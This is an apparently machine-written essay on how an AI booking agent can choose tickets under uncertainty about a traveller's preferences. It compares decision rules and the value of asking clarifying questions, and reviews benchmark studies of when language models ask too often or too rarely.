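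Minimax regret would lead to the same choice even if the flight-first ranking had a probability of 0.99, because the rule ignores probabilities. *UCP-Networks* (2013) accordingly calls it reasonable when there is no information about how likely the utility functions are. The rule also needs some limit on *m*. If the agent knows only the rankings, the adversary can set *m* arbitrarily close to 0. The train's largest regret then approaches 1, and the rule hardly distinguishes the three tickets.

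Expected utility uses the probabilities as well. The flight scores 0.40, the train 0.25 + 0.75*m* and the bus 0.35 + 0.25*m*.

| Expected utility | Flight | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| *m* = 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| *m* = 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.475 |

All three tickets tie at *m* = 0.2. The flight is best below that value, the train is best above it, and the bus is never better than both. The agent can therefore book the train without knowing *m* exactly if it is confident that *m* is above 0.2, meaning that the traveller would rather have their middle outcome for certain than a one-in-five chance of their favourite and a four-in-five chance of their worst.

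The table also shows the assumptions built into some of the earlier rules. At *m* = 0, expected utility is the chance of getting the traveller's favourite, and at *m* = 0.5 it is half the expected Borda points. An agent that counts Borda points therefore acts as if the middle outcome were exactly halfway between the other two for every candidate.

### Putting the candidates on one scale

This calculation assumes that *m* is the same for all three candidates. It also assumes that the gap between best and worst is equally large for all of them, which is harder to justify even if the agent knows each candidate's attitude to lotteries.

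The relative size of these gaps can change the booking. If *m* stays at 0.5 but the gap for the flight-first candidate is *k* times as large as for the others, the flight scores 0.40*k*, the train 0.425 + 0.20*k* and the bus 0.475. Once *k* exceeds 2.125, the agent should book the flight. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since it compares one candidate's regret with another's. With *k* = 10, the train's largest regret is 5 and the flight's is still 1, so the agent should book the flight under that rule too.

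*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys ways to make such comparisons between moral theories. One is to find something on which two theories agree and use it as a common unit. For travellers, the obvious unit is money. If a hurried traveller would pay up to €90 to fly rather than take the bus, and a thrifty one up to €30 to take the bus rather than fly, then the hurried traveller's preference is three times as strong, provided a euro matters equally to both. That is doubtful when one of them is thrifty.

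MacAskill and colleagues show that a common unit can also give inconsistent results. They compare a theory on which every extra year of life has equal value with one on which the value of a life is the square root of its length. On both theories, giving nine more years to each of two people of the same age is twice as good as giving nine more years to one of them. If the people are 16, nine years are worth 9 units on the first theory and 1 on the second. If they are 64, the values are 9 and about 0.54. Matching the scales at age 16 therefore gives an exchange rate of 9 to 1, while matching them at 64 gives about 16.5 to 1.

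An agent with no common unit for comparing the candidate rankings can fix the scale by convention. Setting each ranking's best outcome to 1 and its worst to 0, as above, is called range normalisation. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories and compared it to giving every voter an equal vote. Andrew Sepielli objected that it was arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one.

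MacAskill and colleagues agree that the range is the wrong thing to equalise. In one of their examples, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. She is 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range over all conceivable actions, lying is as bad under the second theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is under the first. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even though she is 99% sure that she should.

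They instead propose variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's values to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. One of their arguments measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that gives every option the same value, since such a theory has no influence on the choice. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so equal influence requires equal variance.

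In the travel example, the two conventions agree when all candidates have the same *m*, but they can disagree otherwise. Suppose *m* is just above 0 for the flight-first and train-first candidates, so that their second choice is worth barely more than their last, and 0.4 for the bus-first candidate. With equal ranges, the flight scores 0.40, the train 0.39 and the bus 0.35. The bus-first candidate's utilities have a smaller variance, so equalising the variances stretches its scale by about 15% relative to the others. The train then scores 0.411, the bus 0.401 and the flight 0.400, so the agent books the train instead of the flight.

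It is not obvious why candidate rankings should have equal influence. Sepielli points out that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where theories can be compared, and defend equal influence only where there is no fact about under which theory more is at stake. If there is a fact about how much more a hurried traveller would mind, either convention can get it wrong.

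### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery, the random mixture of options that never loses more often than it wins, also works across candidate rankings. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* explains it as a game in which two agents with the same options and beliefs each choose for the same person. The agent whose result the person ranks higher wins, and chance decides ties. Because the game is symmetric, a maximal lottery is guaranteed to exist, and the agent should play it.

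In the travel example, this means always booking the train, because it beats both alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that randomising is unnecessary whenever one option beats all the others. In the circular example, where the flight beats the train, the train beats the bus and the bus beats the flight, the agent should book the flight with probability 20% and the train and the bus with probability 40% each. Against an opponent who always books the flight, for instance, the agent then gains as much from booking the bus as it loses from booking the train.

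The same method can combine the preferences of many people, in which case the weights are shares of a population rather than probabilities about one person. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects the method to a way of training language models to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival.

*Maximal lotteries for value learning* illustrates the rule with a robot buying fruit for Ann, who likes only one of apples, bananas and oranges, each with probability 1/3. The robot can buy ten of one kind or a basket with one of each. The basket beats ten apples whenever Ann likes bananas or oranges, so it wins with probability 2/3, and the same goes against ten bananas or ten oranges. The robot therefore buys the basket. Ann gets one fruit she likes, whereas ten apples would have given her 3.3 on average. The rule counts how often the basket beats ten apples, but not how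 much worse the basket is when Ann likes apples.

This leads to odd choices even when the agent knows exactly what the person wants. Suppose the person wants as much money as possible. The agent prefers a guaranteed $10 to a 10% chance of $1,000, because the $10 is the larger amount nine times out of ten, even though the gamble pays $100 on average. The agent also prefers a 60% chance of $101 to a guaranteed $100, so caution alone doesn't explain its choices.

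Let *x* be the chance that the larger sum pays out and *y* the independent chance that the smaller one does. The larger sum beats the smaller with probability *x*, and the smaller beats the larger with probability *y*(1 − *x*), because it must pay out when the larger doesn't. The agent therefore takes the larger sum if *x* is greater than *y*/(*y* + 1), whether that sum is $101 or $1 million. If the same gamble is repeated many times before anyone compares totals, luck evens out and the agent's choices approach those that maximize expected utility. For a single purchase, the rule suits a person who only wants to beat the alternatives, but Ann presumably wants to get fruit.

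### The dispute over Borda points

MacAskill and colleagues recommend expected utility when the strengths are known and comparable, variance normalisation when they are known but not comparable, and the Borda rule when there are only rankings. They favour the Borda rule mainly because it uses the whole ranking and responds sensibly to new evidence. Among the commonly discussed voting methods, only those that give a fixed number of points for each position pass the test that the Simpson–Kramer method failed.

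To single out equally spaced points, MacAskill and colleagues add the condition that all outcomes should tie if, in every pair, each is equally likely to be preferred. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to have the ranking "flight, train, bus" or "bus, train, flight". The Borda rule then gives all three tickets 1 point. One could object that the train is safer because it can't be the traveller's worst outcome. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is a kind of risk aversion, and that someone who is neutral about risk when strengths are known should be neutral here too. But being neutral about risk doesn't imply that the train's value is halfway between those of the worst and best outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose the train if *m* were 0.6 and one of the other two if it were 0.4.

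Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, makes a closely related objection. He argues that the Borda rule is non-arbitrary only if there are "hidden" numerical values behind the rankings, in which case the theories were more than rankings. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, describes the Borda approach as using an outcome's position to stand in for intensity of preference. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, use voting rules for players who can rank their actions but not put numbers on them. Since voting with exact payoffs as scores gives back ordinary expected utility, as they note, Borda points are a guess at those payoffs.

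A moral theory may only rank outcomes, leaving no strengths of preference to guess. A traveller probably does like some outcomes much more than others, even if the agent has seen only the order. If the agent considers every position between the worst and best outcomes equally likely for the middle one, it would expect that outcome to be halfway between them on average. The Borda rule also scores it halfway, so the rule has some justification for three quite different outcomes, but this depends on an assumption about how strong the traveller's preferences are.

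The assumption works badly when some outcomes are nearly alike. Suppose two more flights go on sale, and every candidate ranks them just below the original flight. With five tickets, the points now run from 4 to 0. The original flight gets 0.40 × 4 + 0.60 × 2 = 2.8 points, the train 2.45 and the bus 2.15. The agent switches from the train to the original flight because of two tickets nobody would choose. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to such inferior options and to near-duplicates.

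MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size. An option's score is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If the three flights split the size a single flight had, each flight has size 1/9, and the train and the bus each have size 1/3. The train then scores about 0.17 and the original flight 0.09, so the agent books the train again. But somebody has to decide which options belong together. They must group the three flights, and choose whether a night train belongs with the day train or the night bus. Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to assign these sizes. Gustafsson agrees with another critic, Marcus Pivato, that MacAskill and colleagues give no independent reason for the sizes.

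Tarsney's alternative is the uncovered set, which uses only pairwise comparisons, so the agent does not have to guess how strong the person's preferences are. When there are no ties, one option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The agent rules out every covered option. In the travel example only the train remains, and adding inferior flights makes no difference, because the train beats those as well. In the circular example no option covers another, so the rule does not narrow the choice and the agent may book any of the three.

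*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* suggests that this may be unavoidable. If rankings contain no information about strength, a defensible rule may forbid only options that are no better than some alternative under any candidate ranking and worse under at least one. None of the three tickets in the travel example meets that condition. But the paper also suggests that pure rankings are probably uncommon. In its example, someone can give $5,000 to a charity, give $4,999 to it, or bomb a school. A pure ranking could put these options in the right order, but it could not show that the bombing is much worse and the missing dollar hardly matters.

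An agent may also know more about some candidates than others. It might have lottery answers from many hurried travellers but only past bookings from thrifty ones. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney considers three ways to handle such a mixture: inventing preference strengths where they are missing, discarding the known ones, or combining similar candidates first and then combining the results. He finds serious drawbacks in all three but tentatively prefers the third.

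### Plans that are worse under every candidate

Gustafsson's main argument concerns agents that learn something before they choose. Suppose there are two candidates, each with a probability of 0.5. The hurried one has utilities of 5 for the flight, 4 for the train and 1 for the bus, and the thrifty one has 5 for the bus, 4 for the train and 1 for the flight. Before booking, the agent sees the traveller's calendar, which is equally likely to be full or empty. A full calendar raises the probability of the hurried candidate to 0.6, and an empty one raises the probability of the thrifty candidate to 0.6.

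An agent that follows the most probable ranking books the flight if the calendar is full and the bus if it is empty. If the traveller is hurried, the calendar is full 60% of the time, so this plan has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always booking the train gives 4. The same calculation holds if the traveller is thrifty. The agent could therefore have worked out, before seeing the calendar, that always booking the train is better for either traveller. This argument doesn't require comparing one candidate's utilities with the other's, but it does depend on how reliable the calendar is. If the calendar were right more than 75% of the time, following it would be better than always booking the train.

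In Gustafsson's original version, the decision-maker has only two options at each point, such as the flight or the train after a full calendar and the bus or the train after an empty one. With two options, the Borda rule, range normalisation and variance normalisation all pick whichever option the more probable candidate ranks higher, which leads to the worse plan. The Borda rule still leads to the worse plan when all three tickets are on sale, since after a full calendar the flight gets 1.2 points and the train 1.0. But range and variance normalisation then choose the train, because both candidates place it three quarters of the way up. Those two rules therefore lead to the worse plan here only when too few tickets are on sale to show how good the train is.

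The agent could also choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that an agent that follows its favourite theory this way ignores later evidence, and that there is no good reason to let its view at one moment decide all its later choices.

An agent that maximises expected utility with a fixed exchange rate between the two candidate rankings never follows a plan that is worse on both rankings than another available plan. It always maximises the same weighted sum of the two rankings' utilities, and the worse plan would have a lower sum. This is true even if the exchange rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson sees no non-arbitrary way to set the rate, but he concludes that maximising expected value might still be the best approach.

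The calendar example uses utilities, so it doesn't directly show that anything goes wrong when the agent has only rankings. A hurried traveller who finds the train barely better than the bus would prefer a 60% chance of the flight to a certain train. But a different example needs only rankings. Take the three circular candidates again, and suppose every ticket also comes in a version with a free meal, which all candidates rank just above the plain version. One of three pairs will be on offer, with equal probability:

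- a plain flight or a train with a meal
- a plain train or a bus with a meal
- a plain bus or a flight with a meal

An agent that follows pairwise majority takes the plain ticket every time, because the probability that the traveller prefers it is 0.70, 0.60 or 0.70, depending on which pair of tickets is offered. The traveller then has an equal chance of a plain flight, a plain train or a plain bus. If the agent had always taken the other ticket, the traveller would have had the same chances with a free meal. The lottery with meals stochastically dominates the one without under all three rankings, so the traveller would prefer it whichever ranking is theirs and however strong or weak their preferences are. The Borda rule leads to the same result if the agent counts points only among the tickets on offer, because with two tickets it is the same as majority.

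The agent can avoid this by assigning points to every ticket in its catalogue once and never recalculating them. The points then work like utilities with a fixed exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to score only the available options, because nobody could score every conceivable action, and Gustafsson adds that there seem to be infinitely many of them. A booking agent's catalogue is finite, so the agent can score every ticket in it. But the result still depends on what the catalogue contains, and listing three flights instead of one can change the booking from the train to a flight.

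## Deciding whether to ask at all

So far the agent has had to book without asking. If it can ask the traveller a question first, it has to decide whether the answer would be worth having. One test needs only the candidate rankings, while another also needs probabilities, strengths of preference and the burden of asking.

### When no answer could change the booking

An agent that knows the traveller likes the train best can book it without asking how they rank the bus and the flight, because the train comes first in both possible rankings. More generally, if one action is best under every candidate ranking, the agent should take it. If no action is best under all of them, the person's answer could change what the agent should do.

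A gap in the agent's knowledge can start to matter when the options change. If the train sells out, the agent only needs to know whether the traveller prefers the bus or the flight. That preference also matters if the train might be cancelled. Suppose two tickets each give a 90% chance of the train, but the first gives a 10% chance of a bus and the second a 10% chance of a flight. Which ticket is better depends on whether the traveller prefers the bus or the flight, which the agent could ignore when the train was certain to be available.

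This test ignores probabilities. If the agent gives a 1% chance to a ranking with the flight first, no ticket is best under every candidate ranking any more, even though asking would hardly ever change the booking. A question that the test doesn't rule out may therefore still not be worth asking.

### What an answer is worth

The section *The Value of Information and Control* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines the value of information as the expected value of the best policy that can use the information minus the expected value of the best policy that can't. The agent should ask if this difference is larger than the value lost by asking.

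In the original travel example, the probabilities are 0.40 for flight > train > bus, 0.35 for bus > train > flight and 0.25 for train > bus > flight. On the common 0-to-1 scale, the middle outcome has a utility of *m*. If the agent doesn't ask, its best expected utility is the larger of 0.40 from the flight and 0.25 + 0.75*m* from the train.

Now suppose the agent can ask "flight or train?" With probability 0.40 the traveller answers "flight", and the agent books their favourite. With probability 0.60 they answer "train", which leaves the bus-first and train-first rankings. The agent should then book the bus, even though they said "train", because the bus-first ranking is the more likely of the two and a train-first traveller has the bus as their second choice. The traveller therefore gets their favourite with probability 0.75 and their second choice with probability 0.25, for an expected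 utility of 0.75 + 0.25*m*.

| *m* | Without asking | After asking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.775 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.050 |

Suppose being asked a question lowers the traveller's utility by 0.1, meaning that they would accept a 10% risk of getting their worst outcome instead of their favourite to avoid it. The agent should then ask if *m* is 0.1 but not if it is 0.9. The candidate rankings and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so whether to ask depends on strengths of preference. If the traveller likes the train nearly as much as their favourite under every candidate ranking, the agent can book the train with little loss to them. The agent doesn't need to know *m* exactly, since it should ask whenever *m* is below 0.8.

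No question can be worth more to the agent than knowing the traveller's full ranking. At *m* = 0.9, knowing the full ranking would raise the agent's result from 0.925 to 1. That gain of 0.075 is less than the cost of asking, so the agent can rule out every question without considering each one. At *m* = 0.1, knowing the full ranking would add 0.6.

According to the textbook, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns, and it is zero if the same decision is best whatever the agent learns. This connects the two tests. Complete knowledge of the ranking has no value if one ticket is best under every candidate ranking, however strong or weak the preferences are. Otherwise it has some value, though perhaps very little.

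Even when complete knowledge would be worth a lot, a particular question may be worth nothing. Suppose the agent can only ask whether the traveller dislikes airports, and that 30% of flight-first travellers would say yes, compared with 60% of the others. At *m* = 0.5, the train is the best booking after either answer, so the question is worth nothing even though the answer tells the agent something about the traveller. At *m* = 0.1, the agent would book the bus after a yes and the flight after a no, and the same question is worth 0.105.

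An agent could try to avoid needing to know how strong the traveller's preferences are by treating a question as one more action, as the textbook recommends. The ranking then has to include outcomes such as "flight, after answering a question". Suppose the question would reveal the traveller's favourite. If the traveller would rather get their second choice without being asked than their favourite after a question, booking the train beats asking under all three candidate rankings, and the agent should not ask. But if the traveller would answer a question to get their favourite, asking is better than booking the train under two of the rankings and worse under the one that puts the train first. Most everyday questions are probably like this second case, so the agent needs to know how much the better ticket matters and how annoying the question is.

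### What a question costs

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, divide the burden of a question into the interruption, the time it takes to answer, and the delay while the agent waits. In their model, several agents work on separate tasks for one person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. An agent that lacks a piece of information can ask for it, search old records for it, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

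Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the traveller's emails contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the answer is less likely to be there, so the second search has a 21% chance. If that fails too, the third has a 14% chance.

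An agent with plenty of other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it works. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. When several agents have questions waiting, Wang and colleagues show that the best one to answer first depends on all of them together, so scoring each question separately will not always produce the best order. Their model assumes that whatever a search finds is correct, which suits a missing fact better than a preference, since an old booking may not show what the traveller wants this time.

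### When the probabilities come from other people

The agent's prior may come from the choices of similar travellers. This makes its guesses right on average, but they can be poor for a traveller with unusual tastes. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study this problem in *When to Ask a Question*, using a model of generative AI tools, which have to fill in whatever a user's request leaves open.

Each user in the model has *n* yes-or-no preferences. For a trip, each might be whether to choose the expensive version of one part. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference has the same small chance of differing from the group's. The tool can ask about individual preferences and must guess the rest. A user's utility is *n*, minus one for every question and one for every wrong guess.

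In the simplest case, nobody departs from their group's pattern, so one question is enough to identify a user's group. Suppose 90% of users want everything expensive and 10% want everything cheap. If the trip has 30 parts, guessing gives an average utility of 27 and asking one question gives 29, so the tool should ask. If the trip has only three parts, guessing gives 2.7 and asking gives 2, so the tool should guess. It then gets all three parts wrong for a thrifty user, whose utility is zero, although one short question would have prevented this.

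Questions are also less useful if people depart from their group's pattern more often. An answer then reveals less about which group a person belongs to, and knowing the group reveals less about their other preferences. If the groups are equally large, the best number of questions falls to zero as individual preferences approach coin tosses.

Park and colleagues then consider a designer who gives extra weight to the users who do worst. A little extra weight can justify asking more questions. In their theoretical model, however, a lot of extra weight eventually lowers the best number of questions, because every question takes utility from users who already have very little.

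They also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, treating each person's top two as liked and the rest as disliked. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking four questions gave the highest average utility. Giving more weight to the worst-off users raised the best number to nine, and then to all ten. The average began to improve only at the third question, so an agent that judged each question as if it were the last would have asked none. Boutilier had raised this problem about medical interviews in 2002.

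For an agent that serves one person, the lesson is more about the agent's prior than about fairness between users. If the agent assigns a low probability to unusual tastes, it will see little value in asking questions, and without asking, it may never learn that this person has such tastes.

### Models that ask when they could act

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when missing information matters. The tasks involve allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment for a group, and matching two sets of people. In each task, the information may be incomplete in one respect, or the stated requirements may be impossible to meet. The model has to act, ask about a preference, ask about the group's objective, or propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

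In one task, four residents have to choose one of four apartments, and the rule is to pick the apartment whose lowest ranking from any resident is highest. The prompt gives every resident's ranking except for one comparison by the first resident. In one version, the missing comparison is between apartments 3 and 1, and apartment 1 is the best choice either way, so the model should choose it without asking. In the other version, the missing comparison is between apartments 1 and 2 and determines which of them is best, so the model should ask. A model that always asks about missing preferences will get only the second version right.

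All the tasks come in such pairs, and exact solvers determine the right decision. Over 4,320 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 92.57% of cases and got both halves right in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted without asking. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on such tasks too. For missing preferences alone, the imbalance was smaller. GPT-6 Astra made 49 errors where it should have acted and 16 where it should have asked about the preference.

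In a further test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 the complete list of acceptable actions under each possibility, so it only had to check whether any action was on every list. It made no errors on the 240 tasks where no action was on every list. All 29 of its errors came on tasks where several actions were on every list, and it asked a question instead of picking one. It may have mistaken a choice between equally good actions for missing information.

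The prompt's description of the required response made a surprisingly large difference. The original prompts named the four possible decisions but were vague about the rest of the response. The researchers added exact instructions, for example that a question about a preference must name the person and the two options, but no new facts about the task. On a separate set of 540 pairs, matched so that superficial features would not give the answer away, the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra got both halves right rose from 76.67% to 98.33%. For pairs with a missing preference, it rose from 43.89% to 97.78%.

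The scoring program could already read almost all of the model's original responses, so the instructions had changed its decisions and not just its formatting. Perhaps having to name a precise question makes a model consider how it would use the answer. The tendency to ask too much depends heavily on the prompt, so a single error rate is weak evidence of how the same model would behave elsewhere.

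On part of the main set, the researchers also asked the models to write down an acceptable action for each possibility, which amounts to doing the shared-best-action test in writing. GPT-6 Astra then got both halves right in 95.19% of pairs, up from 85.74% with the original prompts and 89.17% with the format instructions alone. The request helped most when the group's objective was uncertain, and the rate there reached 100%.

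### Models that don't ask about what matters

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found nearly the opposite problem. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and some records, but both omit facts that another participant, the operator, knows. The agent has to ask the operator for these facts before it submits a plan.

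A solver measures how much each hidden fact matters. It scores a plan's loss as 0 if the plan is the best possible, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise by how far it falls short of the best. For each fact, the solver considers a plan's loss with the fact and its loss without it, and finds the plan for which the larger of the two is smallest. That loss, a form of minimax regret, is the value of the fact. If one plan is best either way, the value is zero and the agent does not need to ask.

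In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. The benchmark includes many facts like the one about vehicle 2, so an agent can't do well on this measure by asking about everything.

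A fact can also lower profit considerably without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. Asking about the price would not have saved the $450, because no plan could have avoided that loss.

The value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time has a value of 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 to one that already knows the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has no value on its own, but has a value of 0.141 once the agent knows the other hidden facts. An agent that considered the ride limit alone would wrongly conclude that it didn't need to ask about it.

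To learn how people answer, the researchers recorded 79 sessions in which 19 participants played the operator. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator for the main test of four models.

| Model | First plans that could not be carried out | Relevant facts learned | Look-alike facts learned |
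|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the look-alikes, so their questions only weakly favored relevant facts. On the 17 larger tasks in one part of the benchmark, they didn't favor them at all. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

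Only 21 of the 235 hidden items in Ask2Decide (9%) change the plan's objective. Most of the others are closed roads, new deadlines or wrong records. Ask2Decide is therefore better evidence about asking in general than about learning a person's preferences.

### Why the two studies find opposite errors

The tests differ in whether they tell the model that information is missing. Li and colleagues tell the model which comparison is missing and list asking as one of four possible decisions. The model only has to judge whether that gap matters, and the only penalty for asking needlessly is a wrong mark. In Ask2Decide, the agent isn't told that a fact is missing. The records look complete, so it first has to suspect that something in them may be wrong or out of date. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't ask "Is there anything else I should know?" The operator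 also sends at most 15 messages.

The models differ too, but that is probably not the main reason. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-using agents on requests from simulated people, includes GPT-6 Astra, which asked too readily in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. When users left requirements unstated in tasks about finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in only 23.0% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 11.8% of cases, and all the other models asked in 5% or fewer.

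The two errors may have a common cause. In both studies, models often fail to work out whether an answer would change the decision. They ask about a gap the prompt points to even when it is harmless, and when nothing points to a gap, they plan around it or ask about facts that make no difference. *PersonaCUABench* reports similar evidence. Of the 609 questions its models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

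Telling a model to ask more therefore solves only part of the problem. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents that can read a user's history but must ask for anything the history doesn't contain. By default, even the best agent obtained only 44.3% of the information it had to ask for. Adding a separate phase for questions raised this figure and the task success rate, but a smaller share of the questions were necessary. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of agents that turn plain-language requests into database queries, found that the agents stopped asking too early. When told to ask two questions, they mostly asked about real ambiguities, but when told to ask ten, they averaged 4.8 questions about real ambiguities, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

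### Training a model to ask, or calculating whether it should

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that uses two rewards to train a model to ask clarifying questions. One reward, called counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer from the conversation with and without the user's reply. The more the reply raises that probability, the larger the reward.

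The other reward concerns when to ask. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request, or if it asks about a clear one. It gains nothing for not asking about a clear request, so it can't collect this bonus by never asking.

On questions about financial tables, the larger of the two trained models asked a clarifying question for 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. An untrained model of the same size that could choose whether to ask did worse than chance, asking for 32.9% of ambiguous requests and 41.0% of clear ones. Training on example conversations alone produced a model that never asked. Without the timing reward, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous requests, and without the information-gain reward, its answers after a question were worse.

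Neither reward measures the value of information, though, because neither depends on whether a reply would change the booking. Suppose a reply raises a model's confidence that the train is best from 60% to 99%. The model gets a reward for information gain even if it would have booked the train anyway. The timing reward depends on whether a request is ambiguous, and a traveller's request can be ambiguous in ways that don't affect the booking. This difference matters less for questions about tables, where each meaning usually has a different correct answer. Training also requires correct answers and ambiguity labels, which nobody has for a new traveller's preferences.

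In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent estimate the value of a question while it works. A language model proposes several things the user might want and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights, and estimates how good the agent's next action would be. The agent asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is better than the expected result of acting immediately.

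In a simulated household where the agent cooks for people with hidden preferences, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about six percentage points worse than this method, so getting more answers didn't guarantee a better result. Language models also simulated the users. The method looks only one question ahead, which is the weakness Boutilier described.

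Letting a model reason for longer was no substitute for this calculation. On ambiguous factual questions, general reasoning models asked very few clarifying questions at higher reasoning settings, and their answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they had understood the question.

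Their method also allows for users who correct the agent after it acts. In a test on factual questions, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could do this. In the travel example, suppose asking "Which do you like best?" lowers utility by 0.1, so that asking and then booking the favourite gives a utility of 0.90. If the agent can cancel for free, it could instead book the flight and wait for a correction. With probability 0.40 the traveller is happy with the booking. Otherwise they name the ticket they want, and if that also lowers utility by 0.1, the expected utility is 1 − 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.94, so acting first is better than asking. With a nonrefundable ticket the correction comes too late, and at *m* = 0.1 the agent should ask.

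## Choosing which questions to ask

The most basic question an agent can ask is which of two outcomes the person prefers. The number of these comparisons it needs depends on whether it is trying to find the person's favourite outcome or their full ranking, and on what it can assume about the ranking beforehand.

### Counting comparison questions

If the person never makes a mistake, the agent can find the best of *n* outcomes with *n* − 1 questions. It asks the person to choose between two outcomes, then between the winner and a third, and so on. No method can guarantee fewer questions, because every outcome except the best has to lose at least once, and each question produces only one loser.

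Learning a person's full ranking takes more questions than finding their favourite outcome. Without ties, *n* outcomes have *n*! possible orders, and a question with two possible answers is guaranteed to rule out at most half of them. The agent therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) questions in the worst case. Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 possible orders, so ranking them takes 22 questions, while finding the favourite takes 9. An agent booking a ticket should look for the person's favourite and ask about the rest only if tickets might sell out.

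Some preferences have a structure that lets an agent ask fewer questions. Suppose ten trains leave an hour apart, and the traveller has an ideal departure time. They prefer later trains among those before that time and earlier trains among those after it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The traveller's least favourite train must be either the first or the last, so the agent asks them to compare those two, ranks the less preferred one last, and repeats the process with the remaining trains. This gives the full ranking in nine questions. Finding only the favourite takes at most four, because comparing two neighbouring trains in the middle of the day shows which half contains it, and the agent can then do the same within that half.

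*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2009) proves that the number of questions needed to learn a person's full single-peaked ranking grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. This holds even if the agent doesn't know the order along which preferences are single-peaked, as long as it knows the full ranking of one other person whose preferences are single-peaked along the same order.

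The agent needs even fewer questions if the traveller ranks trains only by how many minutes they are from the ideal time. Each comparison reveals whether the ideal time is before or after the midpoint between two trains. Ten hourly trains have only 17 different midpoints, so five questions are enough to determine the ranking. But a traveller who also cares about price may not have single-peaked preferences, and Conitzer knew of no studies of how often such preferences occur even among voters.

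### Answers that may be wrong

People sometimes misread a question or change their minds. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all nine answers will be correct only 39% of the time. The agent can repeat a question, but a traveller who misunderstood it once may well misunderstand it again.

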